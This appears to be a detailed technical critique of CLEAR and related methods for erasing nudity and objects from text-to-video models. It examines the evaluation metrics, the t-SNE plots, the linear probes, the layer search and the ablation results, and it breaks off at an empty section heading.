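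Residual shares cancel out some detector errors but not others. Suppose a share p of the frames really contains the target, and the detector catches a share s of those frames and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The measured rate is then

rate = p · s + (1 − p) · f = f + p · (s − f)

and the true residual share is

p_after / p_before = (rate_after − f) / (rate_before − f).

The catch rate s cancels, so a classifier that misses half of all parachutes still gives the correct residual share if it misses half both before and after erasure. False alarms, however, raise the measured share. If NudeNet wrongly flagged 10% of harmless frames, the true residual share for nudity under T2VUnlearning would be 8.6 / 57.3 = 15%, not 28%. The top-1 rule should produce few false alarms for objects, since any of 999 other classes could rank first instead. Comparisons between the two categories may therefore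 make nudity look harder to remove than it is.

For objects, the error can go in the opposite direction, because the classifier's catch rate may change during erasure. In *PROBE*, T2VUnlearning cut the average object rate on CogVideoX-2B from 56.2% to 7.4% when only the classifier's first guess counted (top-1), leaving 13% of the original rate. When any of the first five guesses counted (top-5), the rate fell from 71.9% to 26.4%, leaving 37%. Many "erased" frames apparently still show something close enough to the target for the classifier to include it in its first five guesses.

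### Why papers disagree about the same model

Three papers measured nudity on CogVideoX-5B before and after T2VUnlearning:

| | Ye and colleagues | *PROBE* | *EraseSAE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 100, by a language model | apparently the same 100 | 100 of its own |
| Frames per clip | 49 | 25 | 32 |
| Rate before erasure | 61.80% | 56.08% | 28.25% |
| Rate after erasure | 16.47% | 11.12% | 2.88% |
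| Residual share | 27% | 20% | 10% |

After erasure, the model in one study shows over five times as much nudity as the model in another. Dividing each rate by the rate before erasure removes only part of the difference.

Different prompts probably explain most of why *EraseSAE* reports lower nudity rates. Ye and colleagues and *PROBE* both generated 49-frame clips on the smaller CogVideoX-2B, and their rates are almost identical, at 57.10% and 56.14% before erasure and 19.73% and 19.63% after. *EraseSAE* wrote its own prompts, which may call for less nudity or describe it less directly. A stricter NudeNet setting could also lower its figures, but it should then cause a similar drop on HunyuanVideo, where the two papers' rates before erasure are much closer (68% and 78%).

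But prompts may not be the whole explanation. Both papers also used Ring-A-Bell, a public set of adversarial prompts written to get around erasure. On these, the unmodified CogVideoX-5B scored 42.50% in Ye and colleagues' tests and between 14.47% and 29.34% on the three subsets that *EraseSAE* tested. Unless Ye and colleagues chose more explicit prompts from the set, some of the gap must come from the detector settings or how each team generated its clips.

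Object rates can disagree even more. Averaged over the ten objects, Ye and colleagues found the target in 78% of frames from the unmodified CogVideoX-2B, while *PROBE* reports 56%. For English springers, the figures are 86% and 11%. Both studies made 17-frame clips and used the top-1 rule, and Xie and colleagues took their test prompts from Ye and colleagues' benchmark. A gap of 75 points is too large to be chance, even with only 20 prompts. One team may have worded the breed's name differently or matched it to another class. Identity scores differ too. The unmodified CogVideoX-2B scores 0.26 for Donald Trump in one study and 0.65 in the other.

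*CleanVideo* counts nudity by clip instead of by frame, which can give a very different result. Suppose a method is tested on 100 clips of 49 frames each and leaves one nude frame in each of 20 clips. It fails on 0.4% of frames (20 / 4,900), but on 20% of clips if one nude frame is enough to fail a clip. The percentage of clips is more relevant for a service that must not show any nudity.

### Measuring what survives

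Xie and colleagues also report three scores to check that a method hasn't ruined the rest of the video. Overall consistency measures how closely the clip matches its original prompt, using ViCLIP, a model that turns videos and texts into comparable vectors. Imaging quality comes from MUSIQ, a network that predicts how people would rate a frame's technical quality. Aesthetic quality comes from a similar predictor of visual appeal.

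The two quality scores don't measure how well a video matches its prompt. When T2VUnlearning removed golf balls from Wan2.2-5B, imaging quality rose slightly, from 0.569 to 0.599, while overall consistency fell by about half, from 0.257 to 0.123. The frames were technically a little better but matched the prompt much less closely.

Xie and colleagues use overall consistency to measure whether non-target content survives, but the score is based on how well the clip matches the original prompt, which also names the target. If an edit removes only the parachute from the clip of the stunt performer over a desert, the clip no longer matches the full prompt, so its score should fall even though the edit succeeded. A method can also keep a high score by failing to remove the target. Negative prompting left 88% of the objects in place and raised average consistency for the ten objects from 0.249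 to 0.256.

A fall in consistency does not always mean that erasure succeeded. For parachutes, T2VUnlearning reduced consistency from 0.236 to 0.110, although parachutes still appeared in 57% of frames. Removal alone can hardly explain a drop of more than half, so the method must have damaged other parts of the scene.

Erasing an object can also be expected to reduce consistency more than erasing nudity. A gas pump is often the main subject of its prompt, while a prompt for nudity can also describe a person, a pose, a room and the lighting, which can all remain after the nudity is removed. T2VUnlearning reduced average consistency by nearly a quarter for objects but by only 6% for nudity, even though it removed a larger share of the nudity.

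A better test would compare the edited clip with the second prompt in the pair, which omits the parachute. Scoring the unmodified model's clip for that second prompt against the full prompt would give a benchmark for how far the score should fall when only the parachute is missing. Xie and colleagues do something similar for artists by scoring style and content separately, but for objects and nudity they report only the combined score. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the edited model on other concepts, such as the nine objects they did not erase. This shows whether the model can still draw a church after parachutes are erased, but not whether the performer and the desert remain in the edited clip.

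## What do the embedding plots of parachute and nudity show?

The scores measure a video model's output, but the claim that parachutes and nudity need edits at different depths also requires evidence from inside the model. Xie and colleagues begin with a figure of scatter plots from several layers, with parachute in the top row and nudity in the bottom row. Each dot represents a prompt with or without the concept.

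The plots show activations from the text encoder, not the denoiser, before CLEAR's sparse autoencoder processes them. At each block, a 15-token prompt has 15 vectors, and Xie and colleagues don't explain how they combined these into one dot. Averaging is common, but the vector for "parachute" would then count for only a fifteenth of the result.

Xie and colleagues describe the figure in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, they use it to show that the gap between prompts with and without a concept varies with depth, and that different concepts stand out at different depths. In the appendix, they write that for explicit content it shows "a high degree of conceptual indistinguishability". Both could be true if the nudity prompts overlap at most layers and separate at a few, but they mention no such exception in the appendix. Even where dots overlap in the plot, the encoder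 may still represent the two kinds of prompt differently.

### How t-SNE draws a plot

The plots use t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced for drawing data with many dimensions on a plane. The method starts from the distances between the original points. For each point xᵢ, it gives every other point xⱼ a probability of being drawn as its neighbour:

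p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with k ≠ i

If three other prompts lie at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σᵢ is 1, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, so distant prompts have little weight.

The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The user chooses a perplexity, defined as 2 to the power of the entropy of these probabilities in bits, and the algorithm finds the σᵢ that produces it. Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours, about 1.7 in this example, and van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical. Where points are crowded σᵢ is small, and where they are sparse it is large. The algorithm then combines the two directions into one similarity for each pair, where n is the number of points:

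pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Next, t-SNE places a dot yᵢ on the plane for every original point, at first randomly, and computes the similarities between dots with a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k ≠ l

This is a Student-t distribution, which falls off more slowly than the bell curve in the first formula. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room to preserve the distances between high-dimensional points. In the encoder's 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. If two dots should have a tenth of the similarity of dots that coincide, they sit 1.5 units apart with the bell curve exp(−d²) and 3 units apart with the Student-t curve. The extra space lets gaps open between groups, so some of the white space in a t-SNE plot comes from the formula.

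Finally, the algorithm moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the similarities on the plane match the original ones:

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Its gradient gives the direction in which to move each dot:

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

Each step moves a dot against the gradient, towards dots that are too far away for their similarity and away from those that are too close. Drawing two near neighbours far apart raises C considerably. For example, a pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001 adds 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.023. Drawing two dissimilar points close together raises C less, because it only uses up some of the similarity available to other pairs. The method therefore preserves neighbours better than the overall layout.

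t-SNE does not use the labels to place the dots. Van der Maaten and Hinton used labels only to colour the dots in their plot of 6,000 images of handwritten digits, and the ten digits still formed almost perfectly separate groups. Groups that match the labels are therefore some evidence that the data contain the distinction.

### What the plots cannot show

The size of a group of dots in a t-SNE plot shows little about how spread out the original points are. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots two groups, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they appear about the same size because t-SNE adapts σᵢ, the neighbourhood width for each point, to the local density.

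Distances between groups are unreliable too. Wattenberg and colleagues drew three groups of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this difference at a perplexity of 50, but when each group had 200 points, none of the perplexities they tried showed it. At a perplexity of 2, random points formed clumps. Xie and colleagues don't report the perplexity of their plots, so readers can't tell how much of the pattern depends on it.

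These distortions are a particular problem when comparing layers. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that you can't always infer from the plot how strongly the data are clustered. Their proof uses the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the result unchanged, because the constant multiplies the top and bottom of the first formula by the same factor, which cancels.

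Suppose squared distances are 1 within each group and 4 between groups, so points in different groups are twice as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes them 101 and 104, so points in different groups are only 1.5% further apart than points in the same group. Both datasets give the same plot. The plots for two layers could therefore look identical even if nudity separated strongly at one layer and barely at the other.

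t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that exist. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found this in real datasets with clear groups, even after they tuned its settings. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) repeats the warning about distances but also cites research that ranks t-SNE among the most suitable methods for finding clusters.

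Prompt pairs can also make a t-SNE plot mix two groups that a straight line would separate. Imagine activations with only two numbers, one for the scene and one for the parachute. A desert is at (0, 1) with a parachute and (0, 0) without one, a harbour is at (5, 1) and (5, 0), and a forest is at (10, 1) and (10, 0). Each prompt is 1 away from the other prompt in its pair and at least 5 away from the other scenes. t-SNE keeps each pair together, so the colours for prompts with and without a parachute mix all over the plot, even though a straight line at height 0.5 separates the two groups without a mistake.

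The prompt pairs that Xie and colleagues used to train CLEAR have this structure. If the plots use the same prompts, we would expect the colours to overlap wherever scenes vary more than the concept does. Raising the perplexity doesn't help much, because it brings in neighbouring scenes both with and without the concept. If the colours overlap at one layer and separate at another, that may still reflect a real change, in which the concept comes to affect the activations more than the scene does. But the concept could be just as easy to pick out at the layer where the colours overlap.

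### What the linear probes found

A linear probe tests directly whether a concept can be picked out. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed training a simple classifier on the activations of each layer while leaving the model itself unchanged. Xie and colleagues used logistic regression, which computes

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

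from an activation h, with weights w and an offset b learned from labelled prompts. In the example with three scenes, w = (0, 10) and b = −5 give a probability of 0.993 for every prompt with a parachute and 0.007 for every prompt without one. The probe can give the scene a weight of zero, whereas t-SNE includes every dimension in its distances.

Xie and colleagues trained such a probe on each of the 24 blocks of Wan2.2-5B's text encoder to tell prompts with nudity from prompts without it. The table gives the probes' error rates as mistakes per 1,000 prompts.

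| Block | Mistakes per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 41 to 45 |
| 9 | 38 |
| 10 | 33 |
| 11 | 24 |
| 12 | 16 |
| 13 | 13 |
| 14 and 15 | 10 and 9 |
| 16 and 17 | 6 |
| 18 and 19 | 5 |
| 20 and 21 | 4 |
| 22 and 23 | 5 |

The probe's error rate is flat at first, falls sharply between blocks 8 and 12, and then declines slowly. Xie and colleagues emphasise the tenfold drop, from 45 mistakes per 1,000 prompts at block 0 to 4 at the best blocks. But even 45 is far below the 500 that guessing would produce if half the prompts contained nudity. A probe can therefore detect nudity at every layer, including layers where the plotted dots overlap.

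Higher probe accuracy in the later blocks means that the information about nudity has become easier for a linear classifier to use, not that there is more of it, because, as Alain and Bengio point out, a layer can only rearrange what it receives. Improvement with depth is also not peculiar to sensitive concepts. Alain and Bengio observed the same trend in the image classifier ResNet-50, where the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block they tested.

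### How far to trust the probe results

Xie and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used for the probes or whether they tested the probes on new prompts. This matters because a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can perfectly separate up to 4,097 points in almost any arrangement, even if their labels are random. *Sparsity-Probe* (2021) notes that linear separability becomes trivial with enough dimensions, and Alain and Bengio prefer error rates on data not used to train the probe. The errors of around 4% in the early blocks suggest that Xie and colleagues either tested on new prompts or had many more prompts than dimensions, although limits on the size of the probe's weights could also cause such errors.

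The number of prompts also determines which differences between blocks are meaningful. In a test on 1,000 prompts, a count of 5 mistakes would typically vary by about 2 in either direction by chance. Blocks 16 to 23 all make between 4 and 6 mistakes, so the table wouldn't show which of them is best, but the drop from about 45 mistakes to 5 is far too large to be chance.

A probe may also be detecting something simpler than the concept. Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, recommend comparing every probe with a classifier that uses only which words occur in a sentence. Their probe for ambiguous sentences, which used one layer of the language model BERT, was right 58% of the time. That looks better than guessing, but the word-based classifier reached 66%. Another probe distinguished complex sentences from simple ones well even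 where t-SNE showed no separate groups, so they advise running probes before looking at plots. This probe could have relied on sentence length, though, because the complex English sentences averaged 25 words and the simple ones 14.

A classifier could tell CLEAR prompts with a concept from those without it by their wording or their length. Many nudity prompts presumably contain "naked", "nude" or a similar word, and a list of such words might classify most of them correctly. In the published parachute example, the prompt without the concept is three words shorter. Xie and colleagues report no comparison with a word-based classifier, so the accuracy of over 95% at block 0 may reflect little more than vocabulary.

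The improvement in later blocks is harder to explain this way, since the words are the same at every block. Perhaps the early mistakes involve prompts such as "wearing nothing but a hat", where no single word indicates nudity and the encoder has to combine several. A list of the prompts that the probe misclassified at block 0 but not at block 18 would help test this.

### The missing probe for parachutes

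The probe results cover only nudity. For parachutes, the only evidence of how the encoder represents the concept is the t-SNE plots, which can't show how separable it is at each layer. Xie and colleagues also compare the results of erasing at different layers, but that measures the effect of an edit, not how the encoder represents the concept.

A parachute probe might make almost no mistakes from block 0 onwards, because prompts for a parachute normally contain the word "parachute". That would fit the claim that objects stand out early, but it could also happen because a parachute has one usual name while people describe nudity in many ways. Testing nudity prompts that all contain the word "naked" would separate the two explanations. If the probe then did equally well at every depth, the late improvement would have more to do with wording than with nudity.

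Accuracy for parachutes could instead rise with depth as it does for nudity, which would weaken the contrast between the two concepts. Accuracy could also fall in the last blocks. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the middle layers of BERT and GPT-2 did much better than the upper ones on their tasks, so ResNet-50's steady improvement is not a general rule. Training 24 more logistic regressions would take much less computing power than generating a single set of test videos.

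### "Concept-layer topological alignment"

Xie and colleagues use the term "concept-layer topological alignment" to mean that each concept is easiest to distinguish from everything else in the prompt at certain layers. "Alignment" here refers to the match between a concept and a layer, not to aligning an AI system with human values.

The word "topological" goes beyond what the paper measures. Topological properties, such as whether a shape is in one piece or whether one set surrounds another, survive stretching and bending. The probes measure linear separability, or how well a flat cut can divide two sets of points, and bending can destroy that. For example, a straight line can divide two parallel strips of dots. If the strips are bent into a small ring inside a larger one, they still don't touch, but no straight line can divide them.

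Under the full definition, the concept also forms a "linearly isolatable subspace" and is "maximally disentangled" from the rest of the prompt, which is a stronger claim than separability. In the earlier example, an ordinary clothed person had the activation (1, 0) and nudity pointed along (0.6, 0.8). Adding nudity gives (1.6, 0.8), and a probe that uses only the second number can tell the two apart perfectly. Yet removing everything along the nudity direction reduces the first number in the clothed person's activation by over a third. A low probe error shows that the encoder distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that an edit can remove one without harming the other.

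To support their account, Xie and colleagues cite *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of chat models that they say shows safety concepts become linearly isolatable only at specific layers. Li and colleagues scaled the weights of one layer at a time up or down by 10% or 20% and counted how many harmless requests the model then refused. They chose the layer where the count changed most, the 13th in Llama 3 and the 18th in Qwen2.5. This test identifies a layer that strongly influences refusals, which may not be the layer where harmful and harmless requests are easiest to separate. They also started at the 11th layer, assuming that earlier layers are not sensitive to safety. In the encoder that Xie and colleagues probed, a linear classifier could already recognise nudity with more than 95% accuracy at the first block.

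## How does CLEAR choose a layer and erase there?

CLEAR (Concept-Layer Erasure Alignment Framework) searches for a layer while training a sparse autoencoder, rather than using linear probes to choose one. A single training run therefore determines both which block of the text encoder to edit and what to subtract there. Xie and colleagues repeat the run for each concept, and each run takes about two hours on one H100 GPU.

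An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote the training data, which consists of prompt pairs like the one with the parachute over the desert. Xie and colleagues kept the test prompts out of this data. Training needs no videos because every loss depends only on the text encoder's activations. The search therefore doesn't test whether an edit at the chosen block removes the concept from a video or leaves the rest of the video intact.

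### Weights over the layers

Gradient descent improves a setting by changing it slightly, but there is nothing between block 6 and block 7. CLEAR avoids this problem by mixing the blocks. Each block k has a learnable preference αₖ, equal for all 24 at the start, and its weight in the mixture is

pₖ = exp((log αₖ + gₖ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log αⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced this formula to train networks containing discrete choices with ordinary backpropagation. The noise gₖ equals −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Picking the block with the largest log αₖ + gₖ would select each block with a probability proportional to its α, so blocks with a low α would sometimes be selected.

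The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Without the noise, each weight is αₖ raised to the power 1/τ, divided by the sum of these powers over all blocks. If three blocks have preferences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weights equal those preferences at τ = 1 and are 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001 at τ = 0.1. Xie and colleagues lower τ linearly from 1 to 0.1, so training starts with a broad mixture and ends with almost all the weight on one block.

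Jang and colleagues also recommend starting at a high temperature, because at low temperatures the gradients vary widely from one random draw to the next. In one set of experiments they stopped at 0.5, whereas CLEAR goes down to 0.1, so its last updates may be quite noisy.

### One autoencoder for all blocks

The vectors have the same length at every block, so one sparse autoencoder can process them all. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) had already done this for language models, treating the activations at each layer as separate training examples. CLEAR instead weights the blocks by p:

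L_SAE = ‖h_l − Σ p_l ĥ_l‖² + λ‖f_l‖₁

Here h_l is the activation at block l, ĥ_l is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, f_l contains the feature values and λ is 0.0001.

As printed, the formula compares one block's activation with a mixture of reconstructions from all blocks. The paper's pseudocode mixes the activations before they enter the autoencoder and omits the weights. The two versions agree once nearly all the weight is on one block, but they could affect the early search differently.

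The autoencoder gradually specialises in the block with the most weight. Xie and colleagues present this as a benefit, because the final autoencoder fits the block where they use it. But a chance early lead could also persist, because a block with more weight gets more training, which may make its features look cleaner and raise its weight further. The paper doesn't report whether repeated searches for the same concept end at the same block.

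### Separating the concept from the rest of the prompt

CLEAR next estimates how much each feature belongs to the concept. It runs the negative prompts, the ones without the concept, through the encoder and the autoencoder, and divides each feature's activation by the largest one:

m_shared⁽ⁱ⁾ = f_neg⁽ⁱ⁾ / (maxₖ f_neg⁽ᵏ⁾ + ε)

m_spec⁽ⁱ⁾ = 1 − m_shared⁽ⁱ⁾

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The first set of weights is the shared mask and the second is the specificity mask.

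Suppose there are only three features, which respond to outdoor scenes, sky and parachutes, and their activations on the negative prompts are (4, 1, 0). The shared mask is (1, 0.25, 0) and the specificity mask is (0, 0.75, 1). If the positive prompts produce (4, 2, 3), multiplying by each mask and adding up gives the two totals that Xie and colleagues call energies:

S_uni = 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0 = 4.5

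S_spe = 4 × 0 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 1 = 4.5

The contrastive loss compares them:

L_con = log(1 + S_uni / (S_spe + ε))

When the energies are equal, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the parachute feature rises from 3 to 9 at another block, S_spe becomes 10.5 and the loss falls to 0.357, so the search favours that block.

The loss L_con is low when features that are weak on the negative prompts make up most of the activity on the positive ones. This differs from the separability that the probes measured, because a probe can use any direction that divides the two kinds of prompt, however small its share of the activation.

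The masks depend only on the negative prompts, so a feature counts as specific if it is nearly inactive on them, whether or not it responds to the target. In the example, the sky feature would have a specificity of 0.75 even if parachutes had no effect on it. Another problem is that dividing by the largest activation makes a feature's specificity depend on other features. If the outdoor feature averaged 100 instead of 4, the sky feature's specificity would rise to 0.99 even though its own activation stayed the same. Features for scenes that appear in only a few training prompts may also look specific, because they average close to zero over the whole negative set.

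*EraseSAE* avoids this by scoring a feature above zero only if it responds more to the target than to anything else. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a method for image generators, also scores features by their relevance to the concept. It uses the scores to choose a cross-attention block, then discards every feature there that scores below a fifth of the highest score. CLEAR has no such cutoff, so every feature with nonzero specificity keeps some weight in the edit.

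### Alternating updates

Each training step has two halves. With the layer weights p fixed, CLEAR updates the autoencoder to reduce L_SAE. It then holds the autoencoder fixed and updates the preferences α to reduce

L_CLEAR = L_con + L_SAE

The second term penalizes blocks where the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, since subtracting badly reconstructed features would be unreliable. Xie and colleagues say this penalty is why CLEAR chose block 18 for nudity, even though the probes made slightly fewer errors at block 21.

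The balance between the terms is uncertain. L_con is usually around 1, whereas L_SAE sums squared errors over thousands of entries and depends on the size of the activations. If Xie and colleagues didn't rescale L_SAE, CLEAR could choose blocks because their activations, and therefore their errors, are small.

Training runs for 2,500 steps for most concepts and 3,750 for nudity, with 16 examples per step. CLEAR then selects the block with the highest α from the 24 candidates.

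### The edit at run time

When a user submits a prompt, the text encoder runs normally up to the chosen block. The autoencoder computes the features f of the activation h there, and CLEAR subtracts the part it attributes to the concept:

v = W_dec(f ⊙ m_spec)

h′ = h − γv

W_dec holds the decoder's directions, and γ sets the strength. The remaining blocks process h′ as usual, and the denoiser receives the result. The extra computation is negligible because the encoder runs only once per prompt. The model's weights don't change.

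In the three-feature example, a parachute prompt with features (4, 2, 3) gives v = 1.5 times the sky direction plus 3 times the parachute direction. Subtracting v at γ = 1 leaves (4, 0.5, 0), which removes the parachute and greatly weakens the sky. Xie and colleagues use γ = 10 in the nudity experiments, which would give (4, −13, −27) here. This pushes the activation far in the opposite direction and makes any mistake in the mask ten times as large. A factor slightly above 1 would be easy to justify because the sparsity penalty tends to shrink feature values, but this shrinkage is unlikely to explain a factor of ten.

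Methods for image generators also make features negative. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes multiplying the selected features by a negative number before returning the activation to the denoiser. In some of its tests, this happens only at positions where at least one concept feature exceeds its average over the dataset. CLEAR's formula has no such condition, so a prompt about an empty sky, with features (4, 1, 0), would still lose 7.5 from its sky feature.

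In one experiment, Xie and colleagues checked the effect on unrelated prompts by erasing cassette players and chain saws together, both at block 18, and generating the other objects. Average overall consistency, the similarity between video and prompt, fell from 0.246 to 0.218, a moderate loss for two edits at once. Imaging quality rose slightly. The paper doesn't report how often the classifier still recognised the other objects.

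### How much it removes

The table gives the generation rates, in percent of frames, that Xie and colleagues report for CLEAR and the methods they compared it with.

| Method | Wan2.2-5B, ten objects | Wan2.2-5B, nudity | CogVideoX-2B, ten objects | CogVideoX-2B, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 61.8 | 67.3 | 56.2 | 56.14 |
| Negative prompting | 54.3 | 55.5 | 26.9 | 42.82 |
| SAFREE | 28.1 | 48.7 | 14.6 | 35.16 |
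| T2VUnlearning | 24.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.63 |
| VideoEraser | – | – | – | 19.22 |
| CLEAR | 12.8 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 14.63 |

CLEAR has the lowest reported rate in every column, but its lead on CogVideoX objects appears to be an arithmetic error. The ten rates in the paper's table average 8.2%, not the reported 7.1%, which puts CLEAR slightly behind T2VUnlearning. Leaving one of the two 10.6% entries, for gas pumps and parachutes, out of the sum would produce exactly this difference. T2VUnlearning also has the lower rate for six of the ten objects and ties on a seventh.

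CLEAR's lead on Wan varies by object. It removed cassette players completely and reduced French horns from 70.4% to 7.8% of frames, but churches still appeared in 27.2% of frames and gas pumps in 31.6%. SAFREE did slightly better on churches, and T2VUnlearning did much better on golf balls, with 0.8% against CLEAR's 14.2%.

Which kind of concept is harder to remove depends on the model. On Wan, CLEAR left 21% of the original rate for objects and 16% for nudity. On CogVideoX, it left about 15% for objects, using the corrected average, and 26% for nudity. Choosing the layer separately for each concept has therefore not removed the difference between the two kinds.

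The CogVideoX results for T2VUnlearning look fair because they are close to those of Ye and colleagues for both objects (7.6%) and nudity. Ye and colleagues did not test their method on Wan, where CLEAR's lead is largest, so Xie and colleagues had to adapt it. T2VUnlearning's results depend heavily on the training strength η. On HunyuanVideo, Ye and colleagues got a nudity rate of 37.92% at η = 1, 12.73% at η = 3 and 1.22% at η = 7. The highest setting also reduced the model's score for drawing other objects from 87.00 to 73.52. The single result for Wan doesn't show how T2VUnlearning would compare at its best setting.

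Independent tests of CLEAR would help, but neither *CleanVideo* nor *EraseSAE*, both from September 2026, compares its method with CLEAR. *EraseSAE* describes its method as the first to use sparse autoencoders for erasure in text-to-video models, although CLEAR appeared at a conference earlier that year.

For celebrities, CLEAR reduced average face similarity on Wan from 0.496 to 0.015, about the same as T2VUnlearning's 0.022. On CogVideoX, VideoEraser did better, at 0.114 compared with CLEAR's 0.180. For artists, Xie and colleagues score each clip by its similarity to the described content minus its similarity to the artist's style, so higher is better. CLEAR scored highest for all five artists on Wan but only for Rembrandt on CogVideoX.

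### Does the contrastive loss help?

Xie and colleagues tested the contrastive loss by repeating the search on Wan with only the reconstruction loss. They also tried every fourth block by hand, which took about five times as much compute as CLEAR's search, and recorded the best. The table shows the generation rate, with the selected block in brackets.

| Search | English springer | Parachute | Nudity |
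|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 4.8% (block 2) | 18.4% (block 6) | 10.9% (block 18) |
| Without contrastive loss | 14.0% (block 15) | 27.0% (block 13) | 9.4% (block 14) |
| By hand | 0.0% (block 12) | 15.8% (block 8) | 4.2% (block 16) |

The loss clearly affects the choice, since without it the search ends at blocks 13 to 15 for all three concepts. Those blocks are worse for the two objects, but in Xie and colleagues' results for nudity, the generation rate is slightly lower without the loss. They nevertheless conclude that searching without the loss fails to suppress target concepts effectively and leads to substantially higher generation rates.

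The contrastive loss may still improve nudity erasure in another way, but the quality scores are mixed. With the loss, imaging quality rose from 0.629 to 0.681, while aesthetic quality fell from 0.520 to 0.490. Overall consistency would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it for this comparison. So there is no clear evidence that the contrastive loss found a better layer for nudity, the one sensitive concept tested.

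The search by hand found a block with a lower rate than CLEAR's for all three concepts. For nudity, imaging quality dropped sharply at that block, to 0.561, so the lowest rate isn't necessarily the best result. For English springers, the block found by hand removed the remaining dogs with only a small loss in imaging quality, 0.622 compared with 0.642 at CLEAR's block.

The reported nudity rate for CLEAR is also inconsistent. It is 11.1% in the main results and 10.9% here, a trivial difference, but 32.9% for the same block in a separate layer-by-layer test. Xie and colleagues don't explain the larger gap, which exceeds most of the differences in their comparisons.

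### Strength, extra layers and a simpler edit

Xie and colleagues also tested variations of the edit on Wan, with nudity as the target. The next table shows these tests alongside their results for T2VUnlearning.

| Edit | Nudity rate | Overall consistency | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 0.231 | 0.555 |
| CLEAR, γ = 8 | 28.4% | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| CLEAR, γ = 10 | 11.1% | 0.175 | 0.555 |
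| CLEAR, γ = 12 | 3.2% | 0.093 | 0.499 |
| CLEAR at two blocks, γ = 10 at each | 30.1% | 0.147 | 0.487 |
| Steering vector | 24.5% | 0.199 | 0.524 |
| T2VUnlearning | 18.6% | 0.217 | 0.532 |

The result is very sensitive to the strength γ. Reducing γ from 10 to 8 more than doubles the nudity rate. Raising it to 12 removes most of the remaining nudity but nearly halves overall consistency. The 11.1% nudity rate at γ = 10 is also the one in the main results, so Xie and colleagues apparently compared strengths on the test prompts and reported the best compromise. That favours CLEAR over methods they ran at only one setting.

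At γ = 8, CLEAR leaves more nudity than T2VUnlearning and matches the prompt less closely. At γ = 10, it leaves less nudity, but its overall consistency is 24% below the unmodified model's, compared with 6% below for T2VUnlearning. CLEAR's clearest advantage here is how its frames look.

The steering vector, a simpler edit that uses no autoencoder, is the average difference between the activations for positive and negative prompts, much like the refusal vector of Facchiano and colleagues. Xie and colleagues argue that its higher nudity rate shows the value of sparse features, because the plain difference mixes nudity with things both kinds of prompt share. But the steering vector does better than CLEAR at γ = 8 on nudity and overall consistency, and worse only on aesthetic quality. They tested the steering vector at only one strength, which they don't state, and a stronger version might have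 matched CLEAR at γ = 10. It is therefore unproven that the autoencoder helps remove nudity.

Subtraction worked much better here than in *EraseSAE*, where it removed only about a quarter of the nudity. This may be partly because γ is large and because CLEAR edits the text before the denoiser receives it.

### Why two layers did worse than one

Editing a second block as well raised the nudity rate from 11.1% to 30.1%. Xie and colleagues also tried strengths of 6, 8, 12 and 14 at the second block, keeping γ = 10 at the first, and got rates of 20.7%, 22.5%, 16.8% and 13.9%. All were higher than with the single block, and overall consistency was always lower. Xie and colleagues attribute this to interference between the two edits.

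This kind of interference is plausible. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReSAE* that activations at different layers of a language model carry much of the same information, so replacing several at once can have effects that tests on single layers don't predict. They reduce the overlap by training each later autoencoder only on the part of its layer's activations that can't be predicted from an earlier layer.

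But a more basic problem with CLEAR's second edit is that the shared autoencoder has hardly trained on the activations it decomposes there. The autoencoder has specialised in the first block, and Xie and colleagues report that the second ends up with less than 5% of the weight. If the second block comes later in the encoder, the first edit has also shifted the activations it receives by ten times the estimated concept. The test shows that this autoencoder works poorly at two blocks, but it doesn't establish that a concept is best removed at only one.

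Xie and colleagues also cite as evidence for a single layer that more than 90% of the weight settles on one block. The falling temperature makes that almost inevitable. At τ = 0.1 and without noise, if one block's preference is only 25% higher than another's, it gets 90% of the weight the two share.

### Amount of training data

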